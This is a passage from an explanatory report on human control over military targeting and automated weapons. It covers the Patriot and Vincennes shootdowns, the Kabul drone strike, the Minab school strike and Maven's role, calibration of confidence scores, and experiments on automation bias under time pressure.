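An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an F-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board identified three shortfalls that contributed to the attacks on friendly aircraft. First, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Second, batteries received too little information from other radars and headquarters. Third, Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and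 its operators had been trained to trust the software.

The board considered this level of automation suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, which amounts to about one per 20,500 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. When real threats are this rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of a machine's alarms false.

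The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. An Army Research Laboratory team had reached similar conclusions. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the team also asked the Army to re-examine how much expertise Patriot crews need. An Army general described supervising Patriot as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen training much. He also reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

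After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Why neither approval nor supervision was enough

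Human control did not prevent either disaster. *Vincennes* could not fire until a person turned a key, and the people supervising Patriot in 2003 could have stopped it. The *Vincennes* crew misreported the altitude, which Aegis had recorded correctly, while the Patriot crew accepted their system's wrong classification. Telling crews to believe the machine would therefore have helped on *Vincennes* but done harm in Iraq.

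The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews both needed independent evidence of what they were shooting at. Fogarty wrote that only visual identification could reliably distinguish an airliner from a hostile aircraft, and *Vincennes* had no fighter nearby to provide it. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Adding another approving officer helps only if that officer has other information, or at least time to look at the original data.

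The case for automatic fire therefore depends on both the speed of the threat and what else is in the sky. It is strongest when many missiles are coming and few aircraft are nearby. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated operation against a saturation attack, and warns that a defence can also fail if operators distrust the machine too much. On a quiet day near an airport, the same crew should use a mode that requires human approval.

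### Drones, and links that fail

Many attack drones fly much more slowly than missiles, so speed alone seldom rules out human approval. With the radar and interception distance used above, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would leave more than five minutes. Late detection and large numbers make approval difficult. Suppose a base first detects 20 such drones at 2 km, and its guns must hit them before they come within 500 metres. The defenders have 30 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per drone if one person approves every shot. The US Navy has adapted the Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to Kunstmann.

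The Pentagon is also trying to get new counter-drone equipment into service faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports on a September 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewing officials to treat delays as operational risks. The memo covers steps such as radio frequency permits, safety reviews and software authorisations. It does not change who approves a shot, but it could affect human control indirectly. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. If so, a hurried safety review could miss a fault that operators would then have only seconds to catch.

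An operator usually controls an attack drone by radio, so an enemy who jams the signal removes the operator from the decision. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, usually operate with human approval but appear able to attack without it.

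How much control a person loses when the link fails depends on what the drone does next. It could abandon the attack, which preserves the approval requirement but lets a jammer stop the attack. It could also continue towards a vehicle the operator had already selected, in which case the operator has approved the target but can no longer call off the strike. A drone flying at 40 metres per second that loses its link 1 km from the target takes 25 seconds to arrive. In that time, someone could walk about 35 metres and reach the vehicle.

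If the drone instead searches for its own target, nobody has approved the specific attack. US developers faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for launchers that matched its target library. Work writes that the missile passed its tests, but defence leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger search areas and longer missions. A data link would have let a person check the target, at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. The war in Ukraine has drawn more attention to the vulnerability of such links, though long unsupervised searches are no safer than before.

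### From missiles to people

One reason to relax the approval requirement against missiles is that they often leave no time for a human check. Speed and flight path can also distinguish many of them from anything civilian, and destroying one by mistake usually wastes little more than an interceptor. The defended ship or base has a crew who know roughly what is around them and can switch the weapon off. US Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its senior review.

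These arguments are weaker when the target is an aircraft with people in it. The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries believed they were defending themselves or others against military threats. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) also examines the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. A rule that permits automatic fire at "objects" is therefore too broad unless it separates missiles and unmanned drones from aircraft that may have people on board.

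People on the ground are even harder to identify than missiles. A missile's flight path shows much of what a crew needs to know about it, but a person's speed and shape don't show whether they are a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. A force attacking people on the ground also often has time to wait, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack.

Supporters of greater autonomy reply that people make these judgements badly too. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that Work cites, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to improve identification, but his examples are from air defence and air combat. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that people can exercise judgement when they design, test and decide to field a weapon, and need not do so at the moment of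 firing. This works well when designers can foresee the target, such as a missile coming in low over the sea, but less well in a street, where what matters may be that someone has just dropped a rifle.

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems, and in a summary of the work Bode argues that decades of using them have gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific uses of force. The concern is that governments will treat a practice that developed around missiles as an acceptable standard for other weapons. The hardest case is a base under sudden attack by infantry. The defenders may have only seconds, as a ship's crew does, but the attackers may be running past civilians fleeing the same gunfire. The lack of time is a reason to automate the warning and the aiming, but it doesn't make the machine better at telling attackers from civilians.

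## Missing and outdated information: the Kabul and Minab strikes

The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had seconds or minutes to decide. Armed forces can also strike the wrong target after hours or years of preparation if nobody notices that a fact is missing or has changed. In August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after its crew had followed a car for about eight hours. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, apparently because the target data still described the building as part of a naval base.

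### Kinds of information gap

Holland Michel, who wrote the ICRC's study of decision support, had earlier sorted bad data into four kinds in *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Data can be incomplete, low-quality, false, or discrepant, meaning unlike the data the system was built to handle. Targeting staff also have to deal with outdated facts and facts held in unconnected systems.

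| Kind of gap | Can the machine detect it? | Can the reviewer detect it? | What could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Only if designers made the fact a required entry | Yes, if they ask what is missing | Another sensor, a unit nearby, or waiting |
| Outdated | Yes, if the record carries a date | Yes, if the screen shows the date | A new image compared with an old one |
| Ambiguous | Often, through a low score or two close scores | Often, by looking at the original data | Longer observation or a different type of sensor |
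| Falsified by the enemy | Seldom, because a good decoy earns a high score | Sometimes, if a detail does not fit | A source the enemy has not deceived |
| Held in an unconnected system | No | Only if they know where to ask | Linking the systems, or a phone call |
| Unlike the training data | Partly, with extra software that flags unusual inputs | Yes, if they know what the training data contained | Local testing and retraining, or human analysis |

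The gaps that software can detect depend largely on what its designers chose to record. For example, a program can flag a missing or old date if the target record has a field for the date of the latest image. But if the record has no field for who uses the building on weekdays, the program treats it as complete without that information.

Ambiguity is the easiest gap to see. When a model scores an object as 50% launcher and 45% fuel tanker, the user can tell that the label is unreliable, and an analyst looking at the same blurred image will probably hesitate too. Deception is harder to see because a better decoy produces a higher score. An analyst may notice that an inflatable tank has left no tracks, but a second photograph will show the same fake. A heat sensor is more likely to expose it, since a real tank that has just been driving has a warm engine.

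An ordinary classifier mislabels kinds of objects that were not in its training data, because it can only assign the labels it was trained on. A classifier trained only on launchers, lorries and tanks will label a school bus as one of those three, sometimes with a high confidence score. Extra software can compare each new picture with the training set and flag unusual ones, though it misses some.

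A known gap, meaning one that a person or a program has detected, can trigger a check. For example, a rule might forbid striking a building without an image from the past week. An unknown gap leaves the record looking complete, so the reviewer has no reason to inquire further. Staff can catch unknown gaps only with checks that they carry out on every target.

A random audit can at least show how common unknown gaps are. If staff closely check 50 records from a list of 1,000 and find two errors, the best estimate is that about 40 records on the list are wrong. The margin of error is wide, and the audit doesn't show which of the other records are wrong, but a commander who expected no errors would have a reason to order a full review.

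If each record shows when someone last confirmed it, software can flag every record not confirmed within a set period. This is a simple way to reveal some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, but no such check reveals them all. Holland Michel's title refers to the fact that armed forces can be sure that bad data will cause some failures but cannot predict which ones.

### What 90% confidence means

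Many programs attach a confidence score to each label. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right, so that of all the objects labelled with 90% confidence, nine in ten have the right label. In symbols, for every score *p*:

P(label is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Testers measure calibration by sorting outputs into groups with similar scores. Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects. It gives 600 of them an average score of 95% and gets 90% of those right. It gives the other 400 an average score of 70% and gets 50% right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

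0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

This model's scores are too high by 11 percentage points on average, and the error is largest in doubtful cases, where reviewers most need accurate scores.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the present system, and they measure accuracy, not calibration. A model that is right 30% of the time in bad weather is still well calibrated if its confidence scores average 30% in those conditions. Its users would then know to look again, whereas scores of 90% would mislead them.

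Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that image classifiers of the time tended to be overconfident. A simple adjustment, fitted on separate labelled examples, removed most of the error. But Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested models on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered pictures in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that calibration got worse as the pictures differed more from the training data. A confidence score that testers checked in clear desert air may therefore be wrong over a smoky city, and the screen may not show that it is wrong.

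Calibration can also fail when the pictures look the same but the mix of objects changes. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of launchers and wrongly labels 10% of other vehicles as launchers. In a test with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it labels 450 launchers correctly and 50 other vehicles wrongly, so 90% of its "launcher" labels are right. On a road with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it labels 9 launchers correctly and 99 other vehicles wrongly, so only 8% of its "launcher" labels are right, even though its error rates are the same.

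Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the question the model was built to answer. A model may be 99% confident, and correct, that a picture shows a two-storey building at the recorded coordinates, even though the people inside are no longer the ones described in the record.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces then received intelligence warnings of another attack that mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water containers, which the people watching mistook for explosives. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, a Hellfire missile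 killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. The drone video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, which he thought was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported that the CIA warned of civilians at the site, possibly including children, but only after the launch, seconds before the missile hit.

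Eight hours of watching did not help because the team interpreted each stop in light of its first guess. The containers looked ambiguous, but the team treated what it saw as clear. It did not notice the child visible on the screen, so it did not know that this information was missing. It also lacked information held by the CIA. Time pressure shaped the last decision too, because the team believed that the car might soon explode among the crowds at the airport. Said recommended adding people to the strike team whose job would be to question its conclusions.

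### A school on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood next to a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials as saying that American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. At least one was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen before launch. Only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war.

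The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead in Minab, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gives the mission's figure as at least 156, the same toll that Minab's prosecutor announced. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded.

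Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, and *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN article carried by KSL, includes the total of 182. Just Security gives at least 165, and Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave a figure of 150 pupils. By any of these counts, the strike was one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

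The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The later images also show that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school was easy to find without satellite images. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* traced years of online activity, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

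None of this reached the target record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the US military's target data, sent Central Command data that coded the building as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told the New York Times that officers at Central Command used this data to create the coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

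An analyst using a digital intelligence tool flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a later Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

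The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. Some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. The DIA had also given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, so nobody was likely to revisit the record for a naval building.

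The Minab entry was therefore outdated, and the information needed to correct it was in an unconnected system. A reviewer who opened the entry saw no blank fields or conflicting reports. Fixing either problem might have been enough. A link to the analyst's tool would have delivered the correction, and a new comparison of images could have revealed the school without that link.

The same thing had happened in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it relied on old maps. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. When several people approve a target in turn, each may assume that someone else has verified it, even if no one has.

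### The warnings and the optional check

The Minab target was probably selected deliberately, long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, says that people normally review targets one last time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite pictures in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison before the Minab strike. They said that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new pictures with old ones.

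Three people later told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software marked the intelligence as old, and that senior officials repeatedly bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams adds that the warnings came shortly before the attack and concerned the list of targets in Iran. If so, the failure is harder to excuse, because the software had flagged the problem and officials knew the data was old. The published accounts do not mention an alert that named the school, so officials may have known that the list was unreliable without knowing which entries were wrong.

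This limits what the alerts could have achieved by themselves. If most records on a list carry the same warning, staff can't use it to decide which building to check first. They have to check every building, leave unchecked ones out of the opening strikes, or accept the risk. CNN's sources said analysts could not update everything in time.

By a rough estimate, a basic check was feasible. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a new image of a target with an old one and search public maps for its name, 1,000 targets take about 333 hours. Fourteen analysts working twelve hours a day could finish in two days. A thorough study of each target would take far longer, but an analyst could notice blue and pink walls and a painted sports field without one. The estimate assumes that recent images already exist, and some sites may have needed a new satellite pass.

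Holding fire on this one building would also have given up little military advantage. The building could not be moved, and US forces hit the base again within about two hours. Planners of a surprise attack have good reason to strike ships, missiles and command posts in the first hour, before the enemy can move them, but that reason hardly applies to a building whose present use nobody has confirmed. Even without better information about its use, planners could have scheduled the strike for night, when a school is empty.

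The Los Angeles Times describes vetting, the intelligence check on deliberate targets, as formally optional. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

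The military had also lost staff whose job was to look for civilians. After the Kabul strike and press investigations of other mistaken attacks, the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to place specialists in civilian harm with its commands. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon has since scrapped it. Such a specialist looks first at the people near a target rather than at its military value, and might have searched for schools around the base. That search needed no secret information, though nobody can show that it would have found this school in time.

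### How much Maven contributed

Within days of the strike, critics suggested that artificial intelligence had chosen the school, but the first detailed accounts suggested other causes. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human error. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile such lists over many years. They said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was fixed and already known.

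Bloomberg's later sources described a larger role for Maven. They agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but said there was also too much confidence in the system. These accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from a DIA database and probably predated Maven, and trust in the software could explain why people accepted the label.

The sources Maven searches for targets probably include the DIA's databases, according to Defense One (2026). An old label can then appear beside current pictures and a list of suitable weapons, and an officer may assume that the label is current too. Faster planning also gives the same number of people more entries to check each day. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing intelligence failures by changing the conditions in which people make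 judgements, even where it did not create the bad data.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program can search far more material than an analyst. This is plausible for a program told to look for schools. But US forces already had Maven, with Claude, Anthropic's large language model, working inside it, and the strike still went ahead. Software that could find a fact helps only if a procedure requires someone to run the search and act on the result.

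Accounts of what Claude did also differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

These accounts all rest mainly on anonymous sources, some of whom had reason to protect an agency or a product. The best-supported claim is that the data was outdated, which satellite images and several separate news investigations confirm. Checking the claims about bypassed alerts and confidence in Maven would require the Pentagon's records of who opened the entry, what the screen showed and how long they looked at it.

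### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon has those records but had not released its findings by mid-October 2026. In March, a preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to US forces. The Pentagon then gave the case to a general from outside Central Command. According to a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command has held it since.

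On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that Cooper called it "complex" because, he said, the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The satellite images show a fence between the school and the base about ten years before the strike. Cooper acknowledged that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which stops short of accepting responsibility.

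In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's October account that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. No outlet appears to have reported the report's publication since.

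The UN mission published its own findings in September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, so its findings did not draw on American evidence about the review. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal duty that a later section explains.

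### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near targets. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating their data before anyone authorises a strike.

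These changes address the gap at Minab fairly directly. A program that compared the DIA's label with the school's website would have found a conflict and revealed the gap. Some targeting experts have proposed a simpler automatic check against services such as Google Maps. That would work for a school with a public sign and a website, but much less well for a family sheltering in an abandoned barracks, who would not appear on any map.

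Flags can also save staff much work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed buildings have changed from military to civilian use, and that the software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Staff then examine about 59 buildings instead of 1,000, which takes about 20 hours at 20 minutes each. The tenth changed building has no flag, and staff who rely on flags may look at it less carefully than before. Central Command would need to keep checking some unflagged targets to find out how often this happens.

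Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If an analyst dismisses a flag, or removes a building from one strike plan without changing its database entry, the old label stays there for the next planner. The changes also do not specify who may override a warning. CNN's sources said senior officials bypassed existing alerts, and more alerts will not help if the same officials can bypass those too. A stricter rule would keep a target off the strike list until someone resolved its flag and signed for the decision, or a senior commander recorded why the strike could not wait.

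Following that rule would require enough trained people to resolve the flags. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the posts.

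## How well people check machine advice when hurried

Requiring a person's approval prevents a mistake only if that person notices that the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether people do since the 1990s, first with cockpit aids and more recently with simulated weapons. They call the main problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

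### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves a strike on a "launcher" although the video shows a water tank on the back of a lorry. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, if the software does not flag a building that has become a clinic, an analyst may skip it.

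In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss changes that a machine aid fails to report and how often they follow its wrong advice. Students in a simple flight simulator watched a set of gauges while doing other tasks, and some had an aid that announced most of the important changes. When the aid missed a change, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid. Mosier and other colleagues had already found both errors among professional pilots.

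*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) gives two explanations for why people may not check machine advice closely. People avoid mental effort when something else will do the work, and sharing a decision with a machine can spare them some of the guilt if it goes wrong. A third explanation is that the machine is usually right. Someone who checks a system that is right 99 times in 100 will usually find nothing wrong, and may reasonably start to check less.

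### Why hurry should make both errors more common

Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while checking it may take minutes. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes models in which people collect evidence until they have enough to decide. A deadline can make them settle for less evidence. It also narrows their attention to whatever stands out most, which on a targeting screen may be the coloured box the software has drawn. Commission errors should therefore increase. Omission errors should increase too, because nothing prompts a person to search the unflagged parts of the screen, and a hurried person can easily skip that search.

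Doing several jobs at once also makes people worse at checking automation. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated system that monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only watched the automation caught nearly all its failures. An officer who checks software well while watching one screen may therefore check it poorly while also answering a radio and updating a map.

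Hurry could also have the opposite effect. A hurried person may ignore the aid because consulting it takes time, or may stick to a first guess. Neerincx and colleagues also note that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under pressure.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support that heavy automation suits rigid tasks with a low chance of failure. She advised against it in military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid can be perfectly reliable. She recommended automating the monotonous work there and keeping people active in the decision. Her advice is difficult to follow when a missile leaves only seconds to respond, but it fits most decisions about targets on the ground.

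### Experiments that changed the time limit

Cummings also worked on an experiment that directly varied how much time people had. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the computer for a plan. In the easy version, participants had five minutes. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again.

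Time pressure doubled the odds that a participant would use the computer's plan more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the final plans did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the pressure was too mild to affect quality, or that the computer's help made up for it. The computer's plans were usually not the best possible but always obeyed the fixed rules, and participants knew this. The experiment therefore could not show whether hurried people would catch bad advice.

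Some participants told the researchers afterwards that they should have used the computer when the orders changed but had been too rushed to think of it. The best hurried plan came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved one pair of missile assignments. With only 90 seconds, this approach is sensible if the aid's mistakes are harmless, but it would be dangerous if the aid might have listed a school as a target.

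Rieger and Manzey (2020) varied both the time limit and when the machine's advice appeared. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for dangerous items, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. In the first experiment, participants saw the advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter limit worsened their performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people working without the aid. In most conditions, though, the person and the machine together did worse than the machine alone, because people also overruled it when it was right.

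In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested more directly how people respond to wrong advice. Their participants predicted students' grades with help from an AI and had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction. With more time, they were more likely to reject the AI's wrong predictions. This is the clearest evidence that a short deadline increases commission errors, although predicting a grade is very different from choosing a target.

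Better information may also fail to help people who have no time to read it. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, studied 29 senior Israeli Air Force commanders over 74 sessions in a simulator as they sent aircraft to intercept an air attack. Complete information usually improved their results, but the less experienced commanders gained nothing from it when they were short of time.

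### Simulated decisions to shoot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow random advice. Participants were first shown pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and were asked to take the task seriously. They then saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

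The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and the second 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A plain machine that answered in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants reversed their answer 65.1% of the time when the plain machine disagreed and 67.9% when the humanoid did.

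Changing one's mind is not always a mistake. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and an adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is:

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.10 × 0.72) ≈ 0.78

If the adviser guesses, and is therefore right 50% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.28. A person should therefore follow the good adviser and ignore the guesser. Holbrook's participants could not tell which kind of adviser they had, because nobody told them which answers were correct. The robot had said that it could process such pictures and could make mistakes. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong to believe in its skill without evidence. Staff who approve targets face the same difficulty if they seldom learn which of their approvals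 were wrong.

Participants reversed their answer less often after first calling the people in the picture allies than after calling them enemies, so they were not simply eager to fire. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to spare someone. They also call for tests with soldiers and police, because their task did not resemble real military procedure. Participants had unlimited time to answer, so the high rate of reversal did not depend on a deadline.

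Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels made no significant difference to whether trainee officers made correct decisions about shooting. In August and September 2024, 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched video clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to shoot or hold fire. A person in each clip produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none.

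The researchers suspected the clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for the last 27 participants. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 participants, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Participants said the wrong labels had negatively affected their decision in 45.2% of cases with the blurred clips, up from 34.2% with the clear ones.

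Several differences could explain why the Australian trainees resisted the labels while Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine. The trainees could look at the object itself, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown picture. Many trainees also noticed a wrong label early on and stopped trusting the rest. Some found the clips too slow to feel urgent, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think may have reduced their reliance on the labels. An officer approving a building as a target from its database entry is more like Holbrook's participants, because the officer cannot see who is inside and may never have seen the software make a mistake.

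Knowledge of AI also affects how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to avoid its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer trust AI more, though the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

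### What the US Navy learned after *Vincennes*

The destruction of the Iranian airliner led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for most of the 1990s. Its researchers worked with experienced officers and built scenarios with many aircraft and boats whose intentions were unclear. They found that the existing displays were poorly suited to these officers' needs, and that even experts periodically lost track of the situation.

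In 1996 Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported testing a new set of displays with eight expert teams. The displays gathered each aircraft's history in one place, and one listed the evidence for and against each possible identity. With the new displays, teams spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, identified more of the important aircraft and boats early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The displays helped officers judge for themselves, but the test did not measure what officers would do if the machine recommended the wrong action.

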